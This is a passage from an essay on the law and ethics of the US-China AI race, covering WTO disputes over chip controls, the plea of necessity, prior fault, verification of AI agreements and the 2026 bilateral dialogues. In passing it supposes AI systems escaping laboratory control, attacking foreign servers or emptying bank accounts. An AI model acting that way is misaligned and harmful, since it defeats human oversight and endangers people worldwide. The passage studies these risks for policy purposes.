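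### China's complaint about the chip rules

China began its own case over American chip controls in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the required first stage of a WTO dispute. It argued that the controls discriminated against China and unlawfully restricted exports. It also accused the United States of using national security to preserve America's technological lead, and quoted an American statute that lists this lead among the aims of export controls. Jake Sullivan's promise to keep as large a lead as possible would also help China's case, because a panel might see it as a commercial aim presented as a security one.

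The United States replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO can't review or resolve. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its companies' 26% share of world semiconductor revenue in 2021, USTR, the office that conducts American trade policy, reserved the same position. Washington had argued much the same in the Russian case, while China had argued that panels could review such measures, though with extreme caution.

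China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025 after a new round of American controls, but Jaffe notes that China had still not asked for a panel to rule on it. After the rule on rented compute came out in November 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining the international trading order, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but the ministry's statement did not mention the WTO.

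Jaffe thinks the case would be close. He expects Washington to do better under a different part of the exception, which covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and doesn't require an emergency. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips would help. But no panel has tested how far this part reaches. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export controls covered anything that might add to a country's "war potential", and warned that this could include practically everything. Other GATT members rejected the complaint, for reasons Jaffe finds poorly explained. AI chips raise the same question, because the chip that trains a chatbot can also train a system for choosing targets.

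Even a Chinese victory might change little. According to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, the United States has spent six years blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Because that body now has no members, the loser of a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

Even if the controls were legal under trade law, they could still count against the United States under Article 25, because a contribution need not be unlawful. The trade exception excuses only breaches of trade rules, so it can't excuse a reckless AI programme.

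### Which obligation does acceleration breach?

Article 25 excuses a state for breaking an international obligation, so a state that speeds up AI development needs the plea only if doing so breaks one. No treaty in force between the United States and China limits how fast either may develop AI. American officials can therefore mostly answer that they don't need an excuse, even if they say in speeches that they have no choice.

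The best candidate is the duty to prevent serious harm across borders. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, that had damaged land in the United States. The ICJ has since recognised a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm to other countries, and in 2025 it confirmed that the duty covers greenhouse gases. In 2001 the International Law Commission, which drafted Article 25, also completed articles on hazardous activities, including those with a small chance of disastrous harm. A state should assess such activities, require permission for them, warn the countries at risk and consult them. It is responsible for supervising private companies as well as its own laboratories.

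A training run in California or Hangzhou might fit this description if it had a real chance of producing a system that escapes control. But the separate articles apply only to harm through physical consequences, so they would cover an engineered disease more easily than an AI system that emptied foreign bank accounts. Lawyers could also dispute whether a duty that developed from disputes over smoke, rivers and radiation extends to software.

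The duty requires reasonable care, so a country doesn't breach it just by moving quickly. A government that tested its models, supervised its developers and warned its neighbours could comply even while racing, but one that abandoned safety checks to save time might not. A government would probably raise the risk from a rival at this stage, to argue that its precautions were reasonable in the circumstances. If a court rejected that argument and the government then pleaded necessity on the same facts, it would be taking what Sloane calls a second bite at the apple.

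Timing is another difficulty, because under the Articles on State Responsibility a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. After an AI catastrophe, a ruling would come too late. But a state can breach its duty to assess the risk much earlier. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its environmental impact, even though Nicaragua hadn't proved significant harm. The most practical complaint to bring would be that a government had allowed a dangerous training run without any assessment.

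Human rights treaties are a weaker candidate, since they mainly protect people under a state's own authority. The United States has ratified the main one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but China has only signed it. The covenant doesn't let governments suspend the right to life even in a public emergency, so a court would probably decide that it rules out a plea of necessity.

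### Acceleration, element by element

If a court found a breach, the United States might plead that Chinese AI had left it no choice. It would easily show an essential interest, since no court would deny that a country may protect itself from military domination.

The peril would be much harder to prove. A court would want evidence that China was about to gain a dangerous lead, but the public evidence shows Chinese companies some months behind and no state project to build AGI. A distant danger can still count as imminent, but only if it is certain to arrive. American officials would struggle to claim such certainty, because the commissioner who proposed an American AGI project defended it by saying that nobody could be sure what China was doing.

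Acceleration would probably not be the only way for the United States to stay ahead. Export controls already provide part of the American lead, and a state has to use lawful alternatives, including cooperation with other states, even when they are costly. Washington could also accelerate only as much as it needed to stay ahead.

Harm to other states would probably be the biggest obstacle. Britain put hardly anybody else at risk when it bombed the Torrey Canyon, but a state that raises the chance of losing control of AI endangers an essential interest of every country, including those that would gain nothing from an American victory. Washington could argue that Chinese dominance would be worse for them too, but it would have to persuade a court that this was a reasonable assessment from their point of view, and most governments would want to make that judgement themselves.

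The bar on contribution is the least certain part of the case. If Washington cites China's present AI models, the US contribution looks peripheral, because the chip controls have probably held those models back. The bar would be a much greater obstacle for an American government that cited China's chip industry in the 2030s. A tribunal that took an approach like the one in CMS would count the policies of every administration since 2018 as contributions, however sensible each had seemed. Under the LG&E approach, China would have to prove the contribution, and could do so only by explaining how its own programme would have developed without the controls. Beijing may not want to discuss that in public.

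China would face a similar objection. If it pleaded that American hostility forced it to hurry, the United States could point to China's 2017 plan to lead the AI industry. But announcing such a plan is a smaller contribution than cutting off another country's supplies.

Neither government is likely to have to defend such a plea in court, since neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Article 25 would matter more if the two countries signed an agreement to limit AI development and one of them later broke it, saying that the other was about to cheat. The agreement would be an undisputed obligation, and the Danube case would be a close precedent. The state that broke the agreement would have to show that the danger was real and that its own actions had not helped to create it, and the judges could consider everything that state had done since signing.

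## Does prior fault defeat a state's moral plea?

In law, a state that contributed substantially to its emergency loses the plea of necessity. The moral question has several possible answers. On the forfeiture view, a state at fault loses the moral plea as well. On the two-acts view, it may still do what the emergency requires but must answer separately for having caused the emergency. On a middle view, it keeps a weaker plea and may act only if it bears more of the burden and risk than a blameless state would have to.

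These answers differ most when the danger is real. Suppose that in the 2030s China is months away from superintelligence and is skipping safety tests to get there. It started its crash programme only because American officials had threatened it and boasted about winning. Talks have failed, and the United States can overtake China only by skipping tests too. The countries could be swapped. The percentages below are invented and based on the assumption that the two disasters can't both happen.

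| What Washington does | Chance that humans lose control of AI | Chance that China dominates for good | Chance of either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never provokes China | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Provokes China, then holds back | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Provokes China, then accelerates | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Provokes China, then accelerates under foreign inspection | 10% | 7% | 17% |

Accelerating is now better than holding back, even though it makes a loss of control more likely. But the danger would have been far smaller if Washington had behaved better in the 2020s.

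### Losing the plea

On the forfeiture view, Washington has to hold back because it started the race. The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan defends such a rule for individuals in *Provocateurs* (2013), using a judge's hypothetical case. A white supremacist shouts racist abuse at a civil rights leader's funeral. Mourners rush at him, and he pulls out a hidden gun and kills several of them. The mourners were wrong to attack, because abuse doesn't entitle anyone to use force. But Ferzan thinks the man had no right to shoot. He knowingly ran an unjustified risk of provoking an attack, so he can't complain of it or defend himself against it.

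The man at the funeral was protecting only himself, which makes him a poorer match than he first seems for a government that taunted its rival into a race. Ferzan treats provocateurs who endanger other people quite differently. In *Othello*, Iago's lies drive Othello to kill Desdemona, and Ferzan thinks Iago would have had a duty to stop Othello if he could, even if that required some sacrifice. A government at fault is mostly in Iago's position, since nearly everyone it would be protecting had no say in the provocation. So Ferzan's rule might bar Washington from accelerating to remain the leading power, but it wouldn't bar it from protecting people against a reckless superintelligence.

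Wars raise the same problem. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, edited a telegram about his king's conversation with the French ambassador so that it read like a snub, and released it to the press. France declared war within a week and briefly occupied the Prussian border town of Saarbrücken. If states lost the right to defend themselves by provoking an attack, Prussia would have had no right to drive the French out, and the townspeople would have suffered for what Bismarck did.

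Some philosophers doubt that rules for individuals apply to countries. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, argues that there is no valid analogy between self-defence and national defence. This objection doesn't help Washington much, because a government that says it has no choice but to defend itself usually relies on the same analogy.

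Forfeiture could also let a worse rival win. In the example, it raises everyone's chance of disaster from 20% to 30%. The rule would deter very little provocation, even though governments would know in advance that they would lose the plea, because nobody would expect a government to accept a one in five chance of permanent subjection as the penalty for its own speeches. It would also encourage rivals to call almost anything a provocation. China's commerce ministry has already treated one American executive's blog post as White House policy.

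### Judging the two acts separately

On the two-acts view, Washington may accelerate but must answer for the provocation. In *Exculpation as Inculpation*, Christopher (2017) notes that criminal law mostly bars people from using a defence they contrived, while most criminal law theorists would allow the defence and punish the contriving. Robinson gives a reason to side with the theorists, using the example of a driver who burns a field to save a town from a fire he started. If the driver lost the defence, he and a stranger could burn the same field together and only the stranger would be acting lawfully. Likewise, suppose Britain had the chips to overtake China and had provoked nobody. If Washington lost its plea, it would be wrong for the United States to carry out the same training run that Britain could rightly carry out.

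The two-acts view also gives Washington a reason to do the right thing now. Robinson's driver would have to answer for the whole town if he let it burn. Washington would be answerable for raising the chance of disaster from 5% to 20% if it accelerated, and to 30% if it held back.

Ferzan objects that it is odd to call the same killing wrong when someone plans it and right when they carry it out, but the objection concerns provocateurs who shoot their attackers. Ferzan agrees that the driver should burn the firebreak, because a plea of necessity doesn't change what two people owe each other the way provocation does. Skipping safety tests mainly endangers people who never threatened anybody, so it is closer to burning a stranger's field than to shooting an attacker.

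Chinese leaders chose to skip the tests and should answer for it. Washington might cite that choice to put the blame on them, but both governments could be fully answerable for the same danger. *A 'Just Cause' or 'Just A Cause'* (Stanar, 2023) argues against treating moral responsibility for war as zero-sum, so that more blame for one side has to mean less for the other.

The two-acts view relies on somebody to hold the state to account, but nobody can do this to a superpower the way a court can jail the driver. A government could provoke its rival, accelerate and promise to make amends afterwards, but if the acceleration ended in catastrophe, the government might be unable to keep that promise. This is a good reason to require a state at fault to make amends while the emergency is still going on.

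### Bearing more of the cost

Criminal law has a rough precedent for a reduced plea. In some American states, Robinson reports, someone who was at fault in starting a fight and then killed in self-defence is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. Robinson dislikes this compromise partly because it treats careless and reckless aggressors alike. A reduced plea for states could avoid that problem if the extra burden grew with how much the state contributed and how badly it behaved.

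People normally have some freedom to favour their own interests, even in an emergency. Under the last option in the table, Washington would open its laboratories to foreign inspectors, which would lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 17% but expose American trade secrets and could cost American companies a great deal of money. A blameless government might reasonably refuse to accept those losses for a reduction of three percentage points. A government that had caused the emergency could not, because it would be saving its own companies money by making others bear a risk that it had created.

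Reducing the plea is harder with AI than with a fight, because a state can't keep the main danger to itself. If an American system escaped control, other countries would suffer too. The risk that falls mostly on the United States is losing its position, so it should accept more of that risk. In the table, inspections raise the chance of Chinese domination by one percentage point and cut the chance of losing control by four. A government at fault should accept that trade even if it hates the idea of coming second.

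The extra burdens on Washington must not be so great that they prevent it from stopping the disaster at all, because a reduced plea would then amount to forfeiture. But within that limit, Washington should not profit from the emergency. Prussia was entitled to drive the French out of Saarbrücken in 1870, but it went on to besiege Paris and annex Alsace and part of Lorraine. A government that provoked a race to superintelligence and won it would have no right to use the result to dominate the loser.

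A state at fault should also offer to put things right before it accelerates. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made a similar argument about war in 1625. In *Defense of Person and Property*, a chapter of his work on the law of war, he held that defensive war is lawful only against an aggressor, and that a ruler who had given another ruler just cause for war should first offer amends. If the other side refused them, he could fight with a clear conscience. For Washington, that might mean offering to lift the measures that started the race in return for an end to China's crash programme.

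### Which earlier acts count?

So far Washington's fault has been assumed, but governments contribute to dangers in very different ways. Ferzan thinks provocateurs lose their right to defend themselves only if they realised they might provoke an attack and had no good enough reason to run the risk. They need not have wanted the attack. This is a sensible starting point for states, but it needs some changes.

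A government may stop selling chips to its rival because the rival's army uses them to design weapons, while expecting the rival to build its own chips faster in response. That expectation isn't enough to put the government at fault, as Ferzan's case of a bully shows. The bully threatens to shoot a woman if she leaves her house. She is still entitled to leave, even though she knows she may then have to defend herself, because otherwise anyone could take away her freedom by threatening her. Likewise, a government that had good reasons for an export control isn't at fault just because its rival responded with a reckless programme.

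But a government's good reasons clear it of fault only for the part of a policy they support. Suppose a narrow control on military chips would have raised the chance of a crash programme by five percentage points, and the government's much broader control raised it by twelve. If only the narrow control was justified, the government is at fault for the other seven points. The military reasons for the American chip controls of 2022, for example, don't justify Jake Sullivan's wish to keep as large a lead as possible.

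Suppose a minister boasts that the country will have superintelligence within a year and will then set terms for the world. The boast is false and the minister only wants applause, but the rival believes it and starts a crash programme. Ferzan argues in *The Bluff* that insincere acts, including pretended aggression, can change people's rights. If so, the minister can't defend the boast by saying that it was false. The rival has to act on what it hears, so a government shouldn't make false claims that it wants its rival to ignore.

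The case is less clear if the minister never thought about foreign listeners. Ferzan would let people defend themselves if they had used a racial slur without knowing what it meant, because they hadn't knowingly run any risk. That is fair to private citizens but too generous to ministers, whose job includes thinking about how foreign governments will react. A rule based only on what officials foresaw would also reward ignorance, because a government that asked its analysts about the likely reaction and went ahead anyway would have a weaker plea than one that never asked. The contribution test avoids this because it depends on what a careful official could have expected. A careless boast should then count against the plea, though less than a reckless one.

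In the third case, an official deliberately exaggerates a threat. An intelligence chief knows that the rival has no project to build AGI but tells lawmakers that it does. The lawmakers fund a crash programme, and the rival responds with a real one. Robinson mentions a Colorado law that treats people as murderers if they lie in court to get an innocent person executed. The executioner does nothing wrong, because he is carrying out a lawful sentence. Likewise, the intelligence chief is to blame for the race, but later officials who face a real rival may be justified in responding to it.

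The liar's motive matters too. An intelligence chief who lied only to get a bigger budget was reckless about starting a race. One who wanted the race, perhaps to have a respectable reason for building superintelligence first, is like the driver who set the forest alight to burn an enemy's farm. Even then, somebody may have to respond to the rival, but it shouldn't be the intelligence chief, who has already lied about the danger. Anybody else in government who repeats the claim should have to show the evidence to outsiders.

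Ferzan separately objects to provoking an attack in order to punish the attacker. In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that he can kill the muggers who attack him. Ferzan condemns this because it usurps the role of the police and the courts, but accepts that it might be different where the legal system had broken down. Countries have no shared police force, so this objection has less force against a government that tempts its rival into cheating on an agreement in order to justify crushing it. That is wrong mainly because of the risk to everyone else.

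### Citizens and later governments

If a state's plea were reduced, its citizens would lose money and security, even if they had voted against the policy or weren't born when it began. Sean Fleming, in *On Sean Fleming*, an introduction to his book *Leviathan on a Leash*, accepts that this is unfair. He asks why young Greeks should suffer for debts that past governments ran up, or why Iraqis had to pay for a war started by a dictator who terrorised them. He thinks holding states responsible can be legitimate under certain conditions, even though it isn't just by the standards we apply to individuals.

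Fleming's argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He compares the state to a fictional character, like Robin Hood, played by different actors. Citizens authorise the actors, and the actors' promises and debts belong to the character, so a treaty still binds a country after its government falls. Without something like this, no country could borrow money for thirty years or sign an agreement that its rivals would trust.

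Guilt doesn't pass to a new government the way debts do, though. A new president inherits the country's treaties, but it would be strange to say the president knowingly ran a risk years before taking office. Forfeiture, at least in Ferzan's version, depends on what the provoker knew, so it is hard to apply to a new government. The reduced plea works better because a state can inherit a burden without its new leaders inheriting any blame. A new government also becomes responsible in its own right if it keeps the old policy. Donald Trump can't say that chip controls on China were only Joe Biden's doing, because his own administration extended them to rented compute in November 2026.

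David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, argues that people who opposed a policy should still share its costs. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he imagines a firm whose workers vote to keep using a process that pollutes a river. He holds that those who voted against it must help pay for the clean-up, because they share the firm's benefits and had a fair chance to persuade the others. This reasoning applies fairly well to American voters, but not to Chinese citizens, who have no vote on national AI policy, or to children in either country.

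In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak bases the duty on willing participation in the state rather than on voting. Many people in authoritarian countries take part willingly, so some Chinese citizens could owe a share, but people whom the state merely coerces would not. If that is right, a state's debt need not fall equally on everyone. Governments could also tax the companies that profited from a race before asking ordinary taxpayers to contribute.

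None of this justifies forfeiture. A higher tax bill for an earlier government's mistakes may be unfair, but people in every country already live with that sort of unfairness. Losing all protection against a hostile superintelligence is a much heavier burden, and Miller's dissenting workers never agreed to anything like it.

### People who live in neither country

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They didn't provoke anybody, so they haven't forfeited any moral claims. They can still demand protection from a reckless Chinese project, and a rule that stopped the United States from protecting them would punish them for American misconduct. They can also object to American recklessness, whatever China has done.

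The figures in the table reflect how an American might see the problem. A Kenyan might think that lasting American domination would be as bad as lasting Chinese domination. Suppose the chance of American domination is zero if Washington holds back, 12% if it accelerates without foreign inspections, and 4% if it accelerates with them. The Kenyan would then put the chance of some disaster at 30% if Washington holds back, 32% if it accelerates without inspections, and 21% if it accelerates with them. So the Kenyan has a reason to oppose acceleration without inspections and to support it with them.

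A blameless American government could reply that it has a special duty to its own citizens. That reply is much weaker from a government that raised the Kenyan's risk above 5%. It owed the Kenyan something before the emergency began, so it can't treat the Kenyan's safety as a favour it will do only if circumstances allow.

Outsiders could have a claim even if a state was right to accelerate. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who gets caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker did nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture, and would certainly still owe it if the emergency had been the hiker's own fault. No government could compensate the world for losing control of AI, so it has to meet its debt to outsiders beforehand, by taking precautions and giving them a say in the decision.

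### When companies do the talking

American companies have done much of the talking about a race, often while lobbying for contracts or against regulation. On Fleming's account, a state acts only through its authorised representatives, so a chief executive who predicts victory over China speaks only for a company. Alibaba's "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" doesn't commit China either.

Some speakers represent a state more officially than others. Jacob Helberg was only an adviser to Congress when he said that China was racing towards AGI, so his remark was weaker evidence of American intentions than it would have been after he joined the State Department. China would also find it harder to disown its state media than its companies. The People's Daily belongs to the Communist Party, and foreign governments reasonably assume that it prints what the leadership wants them to read.

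A state can also adopt private conduct as its own. In 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice ruled that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities chose to keep it going. A state can adopt a slogan in the same way. The White House did so in July 2025 when it printed "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan, whatever American companies had said about a race before then.

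A state can also be at fault for acting on a false story that it didn't invent. Robinson describes a police officer with poor eyesight who goes on duty without his glasses, thinks that a man he is arresting has a gun, and shoots him. The mistake may be honest, but Robinson would ask whether the officer knew the risk when he left his glasses behind. An official who accepts a company's account of a rival's secret project without checking it makes a similar mistake, particularly if the company wants public money.

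A government isn't responsible for what companies say just because it lets them speak. The American constitution protects their right to exaggerate, and a Chinese official who heard a boast from Silicon Valley could find out that it had little authority. But when a company's claims start to frighten a rival state, the company's government can say publicly that they don't reflect its policy. If it benefits from the claims and says nothing, it has less reason to complain that the rival took them seriously.

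### Why prior fault damages an excuse more

A justification depends mostly on what the act will do now, so past misconduct can't easily change it. In the table, accelerating is better than holding back, no matter who caused the emergency. An agent who offers an excuse is asking other people not to blame them, so it is natural for those people to ask how the agent got into the situation.

American criminal law partly reflects this difference. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft statute that many US states have borrowed from, people who recklessly put themselves in a position where someone was likely to threaten them lose the defence of duress completely. People who recklessly caused their own emergency lose the defence of necessity only for crimes that require no more than recklessness. Robinson thinks even excuses should survive prior fault, because someone who arranges to be hypnotised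 isn't responsible for what they do under hypnosis, though they should answer for arranging it. But leaders who plead necessity can still choose, and they are asking for sympathy because the choice was hard.

Leaders can create the public pressure that later makes it hard for them to slow down. Suppose a president spends years telling voters that losing the AI race would mean permanent subjection to China. When experts then recommend a slowdown, the president privately agrees but says the public would never accept it. That pressure is real, and it might excuse a new president who inherited a frightened electorate, but not the one who frightened the voters. Even the new president's excuse would not last, because a president who knows the fear is exaggerated can start by telling people so.

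## What each state may and must do when both contributed

A reduced plea is easiest to apply when only one state is at fault, but both Washington and Beijing have probably made their rivalry in AI more dangerous. Washington contributed mainly through its chip controls. Beijing contributed less, by publicly setting a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Each government prefers to begin its account of the rivalry with the other's actions.

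### Who started it

The events that Chinese and American officials cite all happened, but the two sides start their accounts at different points. Chinese officials usually start with American pressure on ZTE and Huawei, and describe China's development of its own chips and its limits on mineral exports as responses. American officials start earlier, with China's subsidies and its plans to lead in chips and AI, and describe American export controls as a late response.

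| If the story starts in | The opening move is | And the state replying is |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | China's first big chip fund | The United States |
| 2018 | The American ban on supplying ZTE | China |
| 2022 | American chip controls on the whole country | China |
| 2023 | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | The United States |

Going back to earlier dates doesn't settle who started the race. Beijing could answer the 2014 date by citing CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from communist countries until 1994. Washington could then cite China's entry into the Korean War.

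Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson described the same quarrel between a husband and wife in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967). He says he withdraws because she nags, and she says she nags because he withdraws. They compared the quarrel to the endless sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which comes to 0 if you pair the terms from the beginning, and to 1 if you set the first term aside and pair the rest.

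A state can't clear itself by choosing the date on which the race began. It is better to apply the contribution test to one act at a time, because a response can also be at fault. The US export controls of 2022 responded to a real Chinese programme but were broader than their military purpose required. The test won't show who started the race, but it produces a list of acts that each government could have done differently, which is enough to work out what each owes.

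### Does one side's fault cancel the other's?

English judges had a maxim that anyone who asks a court for fairness must come with clean hands. International courts have occasionally reasoned in a similar way. In 1937 the Netherlands complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, that Belgium was using a lock to draw water from the river Meuse in breach of a treaty. The Dutch had already built a similar lock, and the judges would not let them object to Belgium following their example.

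The clean hands doctrine hasn't developed much beyond that. In 2023 the United States asked the ICJ to reject an Iranian claim over seized assets, partly on the ground that Iran had supported terrorism. The judges refused, and pointed out that the court had never recognised clean hands as a general rule of international law. Their caution makes sense, because if a state lost its right to complain whenever it did wrong, other states could then break the law against it without legal consequence.

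The Dutch case suggests a narrower rule, that a state shouldn't condemn a rival for doing what it does itself. The White House can hardly object to China's wish to lead the world in AI after putting "Winning the Race" on the cover of its own plan. China can't object to export restrictions in principle, since it restricts rare earths and has proposed limits on exporting its best AI models. But China can still argue that a particular American control goes beyond its stated purpose, and Washington can complain about smuggling.

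None of this affects what the two states owe other countries. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers*, a 1968 Delaware case, two drivers were racing on a public road when one of them hit an oncoming car. The other stopped without touching it, but the state's supreme court held both liable to the people in the car. The racers' shared fault might have mattered in dividing the damages between them, but it was no defense against the victims' claims. Likewise, an American official who tells a Brazilian that China is equally to blame is only identifying another country that is liable, and the United States remains liable too.

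### Correcting the record

A government that pleads necessity asks others to trust its account of the danger and the alternatives, and its judgement about who should bear the risk. Prior fault gives them reason to doubt all three. A state at fault therefore has to supply evidence that people might not demand from a blameless one, and the easiest way to start is by correcting its own false or unsupported claims about the rival.

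A body would correct its claim if it withdrew the claim, or published the evidence, as prominently as it had made the claim. The Review Commission could explain why it called for a race to AGI in 2024 on so little evidence that China was in one. China's commerce ministry could acknowledge that Dario Amodei's essay was not American policy. A speech about friendship by another official would not be enough, because legislators and generals would still rely on the old claim.

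A rival could exploit a correction by starting the secret project that the first government has just said doesn't exist. Officials can guard against this by saying what they know as of a certain date and promising updates, and they can keep looking for such a project.

A correction can also do harm if it sounds like a boast. To correct a claim that its rival is ahead, a state has to say that it leads. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, publicly rejected the claim of a missile gap in a speech that described how far ahead the United States was. The speech was accurate, but it humiliated Khrushchev in front of his allies, and within a year he was shipping missiles to Cuba.

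### Restraint that the rival can check

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without agreeing on any inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded dozens of bombs within a few months, so it must have done a good deal of preparation during the pause.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. By August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell a small bomb from an earthquake. Kennedy's offer is a good model because it was specific, it would lapse if others didn't follow, and each side could check compliance from outside the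 other's territory.

AI is harder to check than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that it "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of what a model can do are often wrong. They also suggest that more advanced AI might eventually help monitor arms control agreements.

Chips are the most promising thing to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. These include security features built into the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology, so no government could rely on the full system now.

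The amount of checking needed depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the earlier game, a state gets 5 if it accelerates alone, 4 if both show restraint and 1 if both accelerate. Suppose both promise restraint, one cheats, and the other notices with probability d and accelerates too. The cheating state's expected payoff is 5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d, or 5 − 4d. This is less than 4 whenever d is above one quarter, so even crude checks would make cheating worse than restraint. If accelerating alone were worth 13, the checks would have to catch cheating more than three-quarters of the time. People who think superintelligence would bring permanent dominance therefore need much better verification than people who don't, which may be why they often disagree about whether a deal is possible. In either case, the checks have to work early enough for the honest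 side to catch up.

Lower limits on computing power are also harder to verify. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above a trillion trillion calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took. It would also require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in two servers. Inspectors could probably find a hidden data centre with 100,000 chips, but two servers could be hidden in a cupboard. A waiting period for the very largest models would be far easier to verify than a halt, which is an argument for starting with the waiting period.

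A rival could exploit the inspections, because its inspectors would learn where the data centres are and how well they are protected, which would help it steal from them or sabotage them. This risk is one reason to prefer devices that report only how a chip is being used. But it would be a poor excuse for not funding the research, which either government can do without the other's permission.

Export controls make verification harder in one respect. When Nvidia sells a chip legally, there is a record of the buyer, but nobody keeps an honest record of smuggled chips. If China eventually makes most of its own chips, Washington will learn little from American sales records about how much compute China has, and will have to rely on Chinese factories for a count.

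### Paying more, and showing that other ways failed

If both states contributed, both should accept burdens that a blameless state could refuse, in rough proportion to what each did. Washington could restrain its companies first. If their lead is six to twelve months, a three-month waiting period would use up at most a quarter to a half of it, even if Chinese companies kept working at full speed. Beijing could admit foreign inspectors before Washington had eased any restrictions. Both could also pay for better cyber defences in countries that have no frontier AI companies, since those countries would be exposed to whatever escaped.

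A state could exploit a rival's concession by accepting it, giving nothing back, and then claiming that the rival owes more. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an answer in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state should take small steps that it announces in advance, invite a specific response, and keep enough strength to retaliate. If no response comes, it has lost little and can stop. A bigger share of the fault might justify a bigger first step or more patience before giving up, but never so many steps that the state could no longer prevent a disaster.

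Finally, a state must show that other ways of averting the danger have failed. It has done so if officials with real authority gave the rival a written proposal it could accept without endangering itself, and time to answer. International law has a similar requirement, allowing a plea of necessity only if breaking a rule was the only way to avert the danger.

Governments can fake an offer to disarm. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after a full inspection system was working, and the Soviet Union would have no veto over punishments. The Soviet government refused and proposed banning the bombs first. Each could then tell the world that it had offered disarmament. To show that its offer is sincere, a state at fault should be able to explain why it would have accepted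 its own proposal if it had been the weaker side.

A rival could also agree to talks and then stall while its companies catch up. The leading state can reduce this risk by setting a deadline and, during the talks, working at the slowest pace that keeps its lead.

### The meetings of 2026

China and the United States had little cooperation on AI to build on. Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Officials held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

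The two governments' choice of people reflected different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing seemed to see the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. During that time, neither government could have said it had tried the alternatives.

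Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and took it further in Washington in September. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms all of this from the Chinese side.

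If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese servers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. But Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident, so a government can decide that its own embarrassing accidents don't count. By mid-November neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The channel also deals with accidents only after they happen and doesn't slow the race.

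The Chinese accounts of the September talks differ from the American one in emphasis. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which looks like a complaint about chip controls. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. If that is accurate, his position had shifted somewhat in the ten days since he called the safety worries a hoax, but he has not retracted the remark at home.

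On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech about what the next meeting, in Shenzhen, would add. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, so the official in charge of the talks with China also had a large part in the restriction.

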